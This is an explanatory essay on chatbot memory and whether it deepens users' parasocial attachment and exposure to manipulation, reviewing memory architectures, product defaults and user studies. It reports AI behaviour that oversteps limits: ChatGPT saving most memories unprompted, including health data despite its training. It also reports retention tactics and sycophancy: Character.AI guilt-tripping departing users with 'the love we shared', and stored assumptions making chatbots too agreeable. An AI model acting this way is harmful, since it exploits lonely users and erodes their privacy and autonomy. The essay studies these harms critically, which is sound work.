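# Chatbots that remember their users: parasocial attachment, manipulation and the case for stateless design

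## What chatbot memory, parasocial relationships and manipulation are

Chatbot memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps from one session, or conversation, and uses in later ones. A chatbot with memory might greet a returning user by name, leave nuts out of a recipe because she once mentioned an allergy, or ask how last week's job interview went. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had some form of memory since February 2024, as Lee noted in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024). Lee expected assistants with long-term memory to become indispensable, but also worried that users might bond with companion chatbots deeply enough to become over-reliant and open to emotional manipulation. Companion chatbots are those that companies design or market for friendship, romance or emotional support.

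One possible remedy is a stateless chatbot, which keeps nothing about the user between sessions. The case for it depends on how memory affects people's emotional bonds with chatbots and their exposure to manipulation.

### Where the memory sits

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text which words are likely to follow which. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the usual notation, p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), for the probability of each possible continuation y given the text x. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training that ordinarily stay the same for every user. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it seems to remember about a user has to be in x. All of x has to fit in the context window, which holds the text the model can take into account when it writes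 a reply.

This holds even inside a single conversation. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the model can deliver the punchline only because the developer's program sends the opening lines again along with the newest one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the same arrangement and adds that the earlier replies in the transcript need not have come from Claude. A developer can make them up, and the model will continue from there.

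Both companies can also store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets developers keep a whole conversation for longer, across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a thread until five minutes after its last request. But the storage is separate from the model, and when a developer links a new request to an earlier response, OpenAI still bills for all the earlier text in the chain as new input. The window also has a limit, which for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 128,000 tokens (fragments of words, about four characters each), or roughly half a million characters for the conversation and the reply together.

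*RPMem* (2026) describes an exception to the rule that everything remembered must be in the window. Its experimental method stores what a system has learned about a user in parameters, so memory enters through θ instead of x. On two of the paper's tests of cross-session memory, it had the best overall scores of the practical methods compared. If products adopt something like it, deleting a user's memories will be harder than erasing a text file.

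Recall within a session and memory across sessions are easy to confuse because the user sees the same behaviour in both. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls recall within a session short-term memory, which is temporary, and memory across sessions long-term memory, which persists. A stateless chatbot has only short-term memory. At midnight it can refer to something the user typed at nine if the conversation is still open, but it can't do so in a new conversation the next day. The distinction also depends on how a session is defined. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an uninterrupted period of conversation, so a user who reopens last night's thread starts a new session, even though the program may resend the thread's full text to the model. If a session instead lasts as long as the thread, someone who never starts a new thread can build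 up months of history with a chatbot that has no memory across sessions.

Memory is also narrower than personalisation, which means changing replies to suit a particular user. A questionnaire or a purchased marketing file can support personalisation just as well as past conversations can. Memory often adds a user profile, a stored summary of facts and inferences about one person, though commercial products differ in how they build one.

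### A bond with something that answers back

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl tried to explain why audiences felt they knew the people on their screens. They called this "seeming face-to-face relationship" between a spectator and a performer parasocial. They described the interaction as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". The viewer has no obligations and can leave by switching off the set. Later researchers distinguish parasocial interaction, which lasts as long as the broadcast, from a parasocial relationship, which persists between broadcasts. Only the relationship matters for chatbot memory, because users bring it back to the next session.

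Not everyone agrees that the term "parasocial" fits chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) says the key difference from traditional parasocial relationships is that AI agents can "talk back". Cambridge Dictionary nonetheless made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that lists artificial intelligence beside celebrities and fictional characters. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, calls that a false equivalence and asks researchers to stop using the word for chatbots.

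Banks finds that relationships with chatbots do not meet the 1956 criteria for parasocial relationships. The exchange is not one-sided, because each turn depends on the one before. The chatbot does not control it alone, because the user supplies half the material. Many chatbots adapt to their users, so the relationship can develop on both sides, and users put real effort into maintaining it. The argument relies on a deliberately thin definition of reciprocity as exchanges in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's, which requires neither intention nor equality. Banks answers the objection that the relationship is lopsided by pointing out that the one between parent and child is too. Banks also rejects the objection that users merely project feelings onto a machine, because people do the same with their dogs and nobody calls dog ownership parasocial.

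Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, argue that a conversation with a chatbot looks like an exchange but is really two lines of one-way communication, one of which is a series of statistical functions. They say the user helps to write the chatbot's half by supplying the missing context, then experiences the conversation as shared. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, accept that today's systems respond, remember and adapt, but still call the relationship parasocial because the user grants social standing to something that cannot return it. In one of their examples, Borges had added Liv, a personal assistant running on Claude, to a group chat with friends. One friend posted a photograph of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react to it.

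The two camps largely agree about what chatbots do but disagree about what counts as reciprocity. Banks's definition has the advantage that an observer can check whether it is met without deciding whether machines have minds. But a chess program also meets it, which suggests that meeting it shows little about friendship. Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the research and found a tendency to misread parasocial interaction as reciprocal and social once the technology became more interactive. Whichever camp is right, this is a reason to use the word "reciprocal" carefully.

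Memory bears on this argument more directly than either side acknowledges. One of Horton and Wohl's criteria for a parasocial relationship is that it cannot develop mutually, and a relationship with a stateless chatbot seems to meet it. The chatbot adjusts to the user within a session, but nothing on its side changes between sessions, however often they talk. With memory, its record of the user at least grows. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, found that memory gave the relationship a shared past and affected whether users experienced the companion as the same entity over time. It treats that continuity as the user's own interpretation and cites earlier work in which inaccurate or insensitive recall undermined trust.

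A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure that does not know or care for the person in return. The term is still useful for chatbots, although a chatbot with a user profile does "know" things about the user in a limited sense, without caring about them. Attachment is a separate concept that is easier to measure. It is an emotional bond marked by reliance, a wish for closeness and distress at separation. Researchers dispute whether bonds with chatbots meet the clinical definition of attachment. Neither kind of bond is harmful in itself. Gayle Stever, a psychologist who has studied fans for decades, told TechRadar that most parasocial relationships are benign and some do people good (*People are falling in love with ChatGPT, and that's a major problem*).

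### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, but philosophers have had trouble saying exactly what makes it unfair. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential answer in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They use "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean offering someone reasons to think about and evaluate. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the target is not aware of and could not easily discover.

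Two of their example advertisements show the contrast. In the first, a doctor's contact details appear on a health website, where readers have come looking for such services. The advertisement is open, and readers can act on it or ignore it. In the second, the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertisement goes only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. The wording could be identical, but the second advertiser uses personal information about readers to reach them when they are least likely to resist. Lying also counts as manipulation on this account, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from their mother, but manipulation doesn't require a lie.

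*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises an objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, yet they are hardly hidden. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, others as trickery, and others as either one. A companion chatbot that urges its user every evening to buy a subscription is applying pressure openly, so a definition limited to hidden influence would not count it as manipulation. A broader definition counts any influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. But like any either-or definition, it doesn't explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common.

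A second difficulty with Susser and colleagues' account here is that it requires intent. A company that designs a chatbot to exploit lonely users meets that requirement, as does a fraudster who gets hold of a user profile. It is much less clear who intends anything when a model has learned in training to say what keeps people talking. The broader definition avoids this problem because it depends on how the influence works rather than on what anyone intended.

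Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, even when it steers people towards their own goals. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it. Experiments on chatbots call for similar caution, because it is much easier to measure whether a message changed someone's mind than whether it did so unfairly. If a chatbot persuades better when it has information about the listener, it may be exploiting a weakness or just choosing good reasons that the listener cares about.

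The same is true of microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to a person's known or inferred traits. A campaign can microtarget voters with accurate facts about their local hospital or with disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread in order to deceive. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal, claimed to match advertisements to voters' personalities using social media data and online quizzes, but a company's claim about its own product is not evidence that the tailoring worked.

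### Three claims about memory

The argument for chatbots that forget combines three claims, and its advocates need all of them.

The attachment claim is that memory deepens users' emotional bonds with chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues say that a chatbot's perceived "real-ness", which can lead to over-attachment, is probably greater when the system has memory across sessions. But they name personalisation and general fluency alongside memory and do not separate the effects.

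The manipulation claim is that memory makes manipulation and tailored disinformation more effective. The depression advertisement shows how this could happen. Mitchell and colleagues add a reason specific to chatbots: persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is harder to detect than a single hard sell.

The removal claim is that taking memory away reduces both attachment and manipulation. Susser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to online profiles in general, arguing that without detailed records of people's habits and interests, would-be manipulators would be far less able to find and exploit their weaknesses.

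Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false. Dennis, an invented example, is a widowed bus driver who talks to a chatbot most nights after his shift.

Suppose that only the attachment claim is true. The chatbot asks about Dennis's bad knee and his daughter's exams, and he grows fonder of it than he would of one that forgot. Then a dishonest seller pays to have it recommend a worthless supplement. The pitch that mentions his knee works no better on him than the standard one. Memory has strengthened his attachment without making him easier to fool, so deleting it would not make him less likely to buy the supplement.

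Or suppose that Dennis feels nothing for the chatbot and uses it to check timetables and argue about football. But it has kept a note that he is behind on his rent, and he receives an offer of an expensive loan in the one week when he will not read the terms. In this case the manipulation claim is true and the attachment claim is false. The removal claim is also false, at least as stated, because deleting the note would protect his money but could not reduce an attachment he never had.

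The removal claim could be true even if the other claims are false. Suppose Dennis likes the chatbot for its warmth, would have liked a forgetful one just as much, and is no easier to persuade because it knows about him. The company then switches memory off. Dennis has got used to being known, finds it tedious to explain his knee again every night, and gradually stops using the chatbot. His attachment fades and the chatbot has fewer chances to persuade him, although memory had caused neither his attachment nor its ability to persuade him. The removal claim could also be false even if memory had deepened the bond, because removing it might leave Dennis just as attached and also miserable.

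The claims can be connected. Lee cites studies in which people who liked an AI agent more were also more likely to trust what it told them, so a deeper bond could make Dennis easier to mislead even if the chatbot used no facts about his rent. But each claim requires a different test. For the attachment claim, researchers have to give similar people the same chatbot with and without memory and compare the bonds they form. For the manipulation claim, they have to make the same attempt at influence with and without the remembered facts. For the removal claim, they have to start with people whose chatbot already remembers them and remove the memory for some of them.

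## How a chatbot builds and uses a record of its user

All three claims depend on what a chatbot stores about its user and when it uses that material. The large companies publish little about how their systems work, but several research systems are public. These show how a passing remark becomes a line of stored text that can appear in a reply weeks later.

### From a remark to a reply

One evening in March, Dennis, the invented bus driver, types, "My knee's bad again, so I'm on early shifts until the operation in May." *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that would process the remark roughly as follows.

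The first step is extraction. A program sends a language model the remark and the chatbot's answer, together with a running summary of the conversation and about ten earlier messages. The input is P = (S, R, m<sub>t−1</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>), where S is the summary, R is the earlier messages, and m<sub>t−1</sub> and m<sub>t</sub> are the latest pair. The output is a set of candidate facts, {ω<sub>1</sub>, …, ω<sub>n</sub>}. Dennis's remark might yield three: he has a bad knee, he is on early shifts until May, and he is having a knee operation in May. The last is a small inference, since he never said the operation was on his knee.

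The program then checks each candidate against the entries it already holds. It stores every entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each candidate it fetches the ten closest entries, and the model picks one of four actions: add, update, delete or leave alone. The program already has an entry about the knee, so it changes nothing. The surgery is new, so it adds an entry. It updates "Dennis drives a bus" to "Dennis drives a bus, on early shifts until May". If an older entry had recorded that he was refusing surgery, the model could have deleted it because the new information contradicts it.

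Five weeks later Dennis opens a new session and asks where he and his daughter could go for a walk on Friday. The program looks for the entries closest in meaning to his question, because sending the model everything he has ever typed would be slow and expensive. In tests on conversations averaging 26,000 tokens, Chhikara and colleagues' system used over 90% fewer tokens than sending the full text. A variant of the system, which stores facts as a network of people, places and relationships, returns only matches above a set threshold, in order of similarity.

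Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to relevance. A question about a walk will probably score as similar to an entry about a knee. If Dennis had asked about "a day out" instead, the entry might have scored below the threshold, although it would have been just as relevant.

In the last step, the program pastes the chosen entries into the text that the model receives, either beside the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) describes both routes. With a few sentences about Dennis's knee, shifts and operation above his question, the model suggests a flat canal path with benches on Friday afternoon and asks how he feels about May. The entries sat in a database until a search returned them, though to Dennis it may look as if the chatbot has had him in mind since March.

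This design loses information in two places. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) points out that updating and deleting destroy the earlier value, so the chatbot would have no record that Dennis had once refused surgery. Anything the model did not extract at the time is also lost, because later searches cover the entries and not the original conversation. *MemReader* (2026) argues that most systems treat writing to memory as simple extraction and storage, although forming and maintaining the record is at least as hard as searching it. Both papers promote rival systems, but the losses they describe follow from the steps themselves. Chhikara and colleagues' network variant avoids the first loss by marking outdated relationships as invalid instead of erasing them.

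### How products organise the record

Commercial chatbots combine these steps in different ways, and the differences affect how much a user can see and correct.

The most transparent design is an editable list of saved facts. ChatGPT's memory began as such a list. ChatGPT added entries during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* now compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar list in Gemini, to which users can add facts such as that they don't own a car. The advantage of these lists is that each entry is short and the user can read, correct or delete it.

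With search over past chats, the system keeps the original conversations and looks through them when needed. Anthropic offers this to paying Claude users through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search appears as a step in the conversation. If Dennis once mentioned that his sister would drive him to hospital, a search can find it even if no one thought it worth extracting. But the system has to keep the whole transcript, and the search may miss the relevant part.

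OpenAI's "dreaming" is the main example of background synthesis. A process outside any conversation combines many past chats into a current account of the user, without being asked to remember anything. OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2025 to supplement the saved list. In June 2026 it released a third version, which it considers good enough to be the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the system.

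Dreaming is partly meant to keep memories from going out of date. A saved note that someone is going to Singapore in July stays the same in August, but the new system is supposed to rewrite it to say that the trip has happened. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, accuracy on time-sensitive questions in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 one, which still leaves about a quarter of them wrong. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

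In exchange, users get a less exact view of the record. They can read and correct a summary of what dreaming has produced, but OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can use. A panel of sources under a reply may also not show everything that shaped it. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had used the old list to configure the chatbot precisely and called the change "really disruptive". OpenAI lets some users switch back.

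Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory wrote a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this for most users with short topic files that Claude writes during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says users can read, edit and delete these files one by one. The new memory is easier to inspect, but The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that it removes the pause the old system left after a conversation, when a user might decide that the conversation was not worth keeping.

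Memory confined to a project addresses a different problem, the spread of information from one part of a user's life to another. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has a project-only setting that prevents chats inside and outside a project from drawing on each other. If Dennis discussed his rent arrears only in such a project, they would not come up while he was arguing about football outside it. But he would have to set up the project first and remember to use it.

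### What is on by default

Few people change these settings, so the defaults probably determine what most chatbots remember. According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Gemini has learned from past chats by default since the feature was introduced in August 2025. *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the same default for British users. Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos and search history if the user grants access.

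Claude's memory is on by default for free users and individual subscribers, and off for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it. By default it leaves out health, race, religion, politics and similar subjects. Claude does not save some details, including government identity numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks. On these settings Claude should not save Dennis's remark about his knee, and it might suggest a hill walk instead of a canal path. But the exclusion covers only saved topics, so if he has a paid plan, Claude could still find the remark by searching his past chats, which is also on by default.

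According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's memory can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the controls vary by plan and region. The newer memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work, but the page doesn't give a default for personal accounts.

The companion app Replika presents memory as part of the product more than as a setting. It describes a layered system in which users can see some memories while a "deeper system" draws on patterns in their conversations. It says that memory works best "when left to operate automatically" and advises people to delete entries only when necessary. The help page explains how to add and remove individual memories but mentions no way to turn the whole system off. Replika's *Profile Information* says that the app will usually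 remember favourite books and films, hobbies, and the friends and relatives a user mentions, so the record can include people who have never used the app.

Users who switch chatbots can now take their record with them. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for importing memories from rival assistants, and its *Make the switch* (2026) presents the tool as a way to avoid starting from scratch. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini supplies a prompt that users paste into the old chatbot, which then writes out what it has stored about them. They copy that answer into Gemini and click "Add memory". People can also upload their chat histories in files of up to five gigabytes, and Google may use the imported chats to train its models. In April 2026 the help page listed the tool as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom,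 although Google has announced it for British users.

The imported text is a summary of a summary. If ChatGPT has wrongly concluded that Dennis wants to retire, Gemini may receive that as fact, with no link to the conversation it came from. Dennis can correct the error if he reads the text before pasting it. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) examines Google's demonstration, where the pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log", and argues that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

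### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's saved memories. The entries came from a collection of chat histories donated by people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. These people had requested their data from OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. The study covered 80 of these people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found saved memories for 65.

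ChatGPT writes to its saved list by calling an internal tool named "bio". These calls appear in the exported data, so the researchers could match each entry with the message that triggered it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, about one user message in eleven led to an entry.

The main finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases. This method misses requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Den". The trigger words listed in the paper are also English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower, but most entries would still be unprompted unless the search missed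 a great many requests.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them, and data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, in 7%. Over half of the people with entries had at least one in a protected category, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. The 28% figure is less reliable than it looks, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

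The labels were more consistent for psychological content. GPT-4o found it in 52% of entries and agreed with the human labellers 93% of the time. But the category is very broad, covering emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of figurative speech. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Desires, which include ordinary preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in only 14%, so the 52% figure does not show that half the entries are intimate.

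The paper calls 84% of memories directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is easy to misread. It measures how much the words of an entry overlap with the words in the user's history, including earlier memories. When entries were compared only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%. A false statement can consist entirely of words the user once typed, so overlap cannot establish accuracy. In a more informative test, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and judged that 77% stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the entries without support may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to.

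Gaertner is right about who chooses what goes into the record, but mostly wrong about its contents, at least for this version of ChatGPT. Most entries repeat or condense what people typed. But 9% have weak or no support, which comes to almost three doubtful entries for each person who had any.

The study doesn't show how common these patterns are among ChatGPT's users in general, because it had few participants, all of them regular users willing to hand over their chats. It also covers only the saved list, which OpenAI now calls a legacy system, and not the chat history that ChatGPT could also consult or the accounts of users that dreaming produces. It didn't measure how ChatGPT used the entries afterwards, and a record can be accurate and full of sensitive facts without affecting any replies.

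Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool to reduce what ends up in the record. Before a message goes to ChatGPT, a smaller model predicts the memory the message might produce, warns the user if the content is sensitive, and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The user gets much the same answer without telling ChatGPT who wants to quit.

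The researchers adapted openly available models to reword users' messages, either by training them further on data from five users or by including ten examples in the prompt. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that 94% of the rewordings from the first method and all of those from the second revealed less about the user. The researchers themselves judged that ChatGPT's answers stayed as useful in 87% of cases with the first method and 91% with the second. These results are promising, but the test was very small and did not check the most important step, whether ChatGPT saves less after the rewording. A system that concludes that someone likes a band because they asked about it might also conclude that someone who asks about quitting cannabis smokes it.

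### Where the record goes wrong

In one case from the study, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That may be true, but the user could have been asking for a friend or a teenage son. A mistake like this is harmless until later replies build on it. Inferring a trait from a question is more serious when the question is about debt or depression. The user may never learn of the mistake, because a recommendation based on a wrong assumption can look like any other poor recommendation. Stored assumptions about a user can also make a chatbot too agreeable, whether or not they are accurate.

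Facts can also go out of date after the chatbot saves them. In OpenAI's example, someone back home in California asks for a takeaway and gets a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore. Dennis's entry about early shifts has an end date, so a program could in principle stop using it in May, but most facts about people don't have one. If Dennis's operation is postponed and he tells his daughter but not the chatbot, the chatbot can't correct the record by rereading old conversations.

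In the third kind of failure, the chatbot brings up facts that are true and current but irrelevant to the conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this over-personalisation. One of its tests uses questions on subjects outside a user's stored interests to see whether the reply still refers to the profile. Dennis might ask when Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge and get the date along with advice about the steps and his knee. The paper cites earlier research in which needless personal references made systems more intrusive and tiring to use.

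This failure is hard to fix without causing another. Lowering the similarity threshold makes the chatbot more likely to bring up Dennis's knee when he plans a day out, but also when he asks about a bridge. Raising it makes irrelevant mentions of the knee less likely, but makes the chatbot more likely to suggest a hill walk again.

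## How being remembered may deepen attachment

If memory deepens attachment, it probably does so through a feedback loop. When the chatbot recalls something about the user, the user feels known. People who feel known are more willing to share personal facts or feelings (self-disclosure), which gives the chatbot more to recall. As this shared history grows, leaving becomes harder because any replacement would start without it.

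The loop might work like this for Dennis. In June the chatbot asks how his knee operation went, which nobody at the depot has done. He says the surgery went fine, but he was on the ward where his wife died. The program stores that too. On the anniversary of her death, the chatbot asks how he is coping, and he tells it things he has never told his daughter. The next spring a friend recommends a better chatbot. Dennis tries it for one evening, then goes back to the old one because the new one has no record of his wife.

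### Social penetration theory

The loop adapts social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973 to explain how people grow close. Acquaintances begin with safe facts, such as where they work. If that goes well, they cover more subjects (breadth) and reveal more intimate things about each (depth). *How AI Companionship Develops* describes how disclosure brings people closer, which leads them to disclose more. This depends on memory, which human friends take for granted. If they forgot every conversation, they would never get much past safe facts.

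The theory fits chatbots imperfectly. Between people, disclosure usually goes both ways, but a chatbot has no private life and can only invent one to share. The pace may also differ. Human friendships can take months to deepen, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot forms after about a week of regular use.

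Social penetration theory also does little to explain why a long history should make a relationship hard to leave. Research on commitment comes closer, since it treats what people have put into a relationship as a reason to stay. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* cites studies of intimate relationships with chatbots in which users describe investing in the relationship and expecting it to continue.

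### Which parts of the loop researchers have observed

Disclosure gives a chatbot more to recall, as Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's saved memories showed. This is the best-documented part of how being remembered may deepen attachment. According to *How AI Companionship Develops*, users tend to tell chatbots highly personal things that they would not tell another person.

Some evidence, much of it anecdotal, also suggests that recall makes people feel known. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes a TikTok video with 2.3 million views in which a girl asks ChatGPT, "What's something you know about me that no one else does?" The question makes sense only if she assumes that the chatbot remembers things about her. The study of teenagers and companion chatbots that found memory gave the relationship a shared past is firmer evidence, but it also relies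 on users' own accounts.

The weakest step in this argument is from feeling known to disclosing more, because disclosure has a simpler explanation. *How AI Companionship Develops* notes that chatbots are available at any hour and that users need not worry about annoying them or being judged. A stateless chatbot has the same advantages. Forgetting might even encourage disclosure, just as people may tell a stranger on a train something they would keep from a friend because they will never see the stranger again. Users who know that a chatbot stores what they say may be more guarded.

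It is also unclear how disclosure affects the person who discloses. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post, describes a Stanford-led study in which the people who opened up most to AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post concludes that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend, but unhappy people may have more to confide. A 12-month study described in Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots for companionship, which then adds to their loneliness.

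Companies at least behave as if being remembered makes a chatbot harder to leave. Google promotes its import tool as a way to switch without starting from scratch. Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI, a companion service, warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared" and the memories. Neither example shows how many people stay because of a shared history, and Google's tool should make leaving easier for anyone whose main worry is repeating themselves.

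### Four studies that did not vary memory

Researchers have followed chatbot users for weeks and read their conversations, and the results often appear in arguments about memory. But none of the four studies below compared a chatbot that remembers with one that forgets. (Trials that switched memory on and off are a separate body of work.)

The largest study is a trial by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (anything they liked, a set personal topic each day or a set impersonal topic each day). The trial did not deliberately vary ChatGPT's memory, and the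 description of the groups does not specify whether it was on.

The researchers predicted each person's scores at the end of the trial from their earlier scores, group, age, gender and daily time with ChatGPT. People who spent longer ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on problematic use and emotional dependence. Of the four outcomes, dependence had the largest coefficient for daily time, at 0.10. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it comes close to attachment as defined here. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so growing dependence may have led some to talk longer, and the trial cannot separate this from any effect of talking on dependence.

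Participants' use averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and changed little over the four weeks. Both results also cast some doubt on the loop, because use should have climbed if recall and disclosure had been reinforcing each other in most participants. However, one person averaged nearly 28 minutes a day, so the loop could still have been at work in a minority too small to move the average.

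The other result suggests that personal talk alone is not enough to create dependence. With daily time held constant, people given personal topics ended up slightly less dependent on ChatGPT, but slightly lonelier, than people who could talk about anything. The difference in dependence faded among those who talked longer. The comparison is imperfect, because a set exercise, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, is different from confiding a worry, and people in the open-ended groups were also free to confide whatever they wanted. The open-ended groups also talked for almost a minute longer each day.

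Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or, as a comparison group, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed four surveys and gave interviews on the first and last days. Overall, using Replika had no significant effect on their social health or their relationships with other people.

Replika has memory, but it also differs from a word game in almost every other way, since it converses, expresses warmth and has a name and a face. If the Replika users had changed, it would have been impossible to tell which of these differences was responsible. The finding of no overall effect also doesn't rule out an effect of memory on attachment, because the main outcomes concerned participants' social lives, not their fondness for Replika.

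The trial suggests that users differ a great deal. Those who began with a stronger wish for company were more likely to anthropomorphise Replika, crediting it with human qualities such as consciousness. Those who did so reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The trial measured impact as the distance from a neutral answer in either direction, so a larger impact could be helpful or harmful. Because the researchers did not assign people to anthropomorphise, a third factor could explain the pattern.

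*How AI Companionship Develops* tested whether people would bond with a deliberately generic chatbot that had no designed personality. The researchers surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to the chatbot, called "Study Bot", once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their perceptions of the two had begun to converge.

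A few conversations with a generic chatbot were apparently enough for this, which suggests that repeated contact produces some of the effect that people attribute to design. But participants brought expectations with them, and their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of Study Bot. Everyone used the same bot, so its memory, if it had any, did not vary between participants. People new to companions might also have responded differently.

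In the survey, one of the factors most strongly associated with a companion's psychological impact was "agency", the user's sense that the companion can think, plan and act. The paper's definition of agency lists seven capacities, including memory, self-control, morality and emotion recognition. People who credited their companion with more agency also reported a larger impact, but the combined measure can't show how much memory contributes to the association. It also measures what users believe about the companion, which may differ from what the software stores.

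The most recent study, Nguyen, Li and colleagues' *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), analysed 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that were entirely fictional roleplay. The researchers looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's autonomy. Examples include repeatedly seeking support and losing confidence in one's own judgement.

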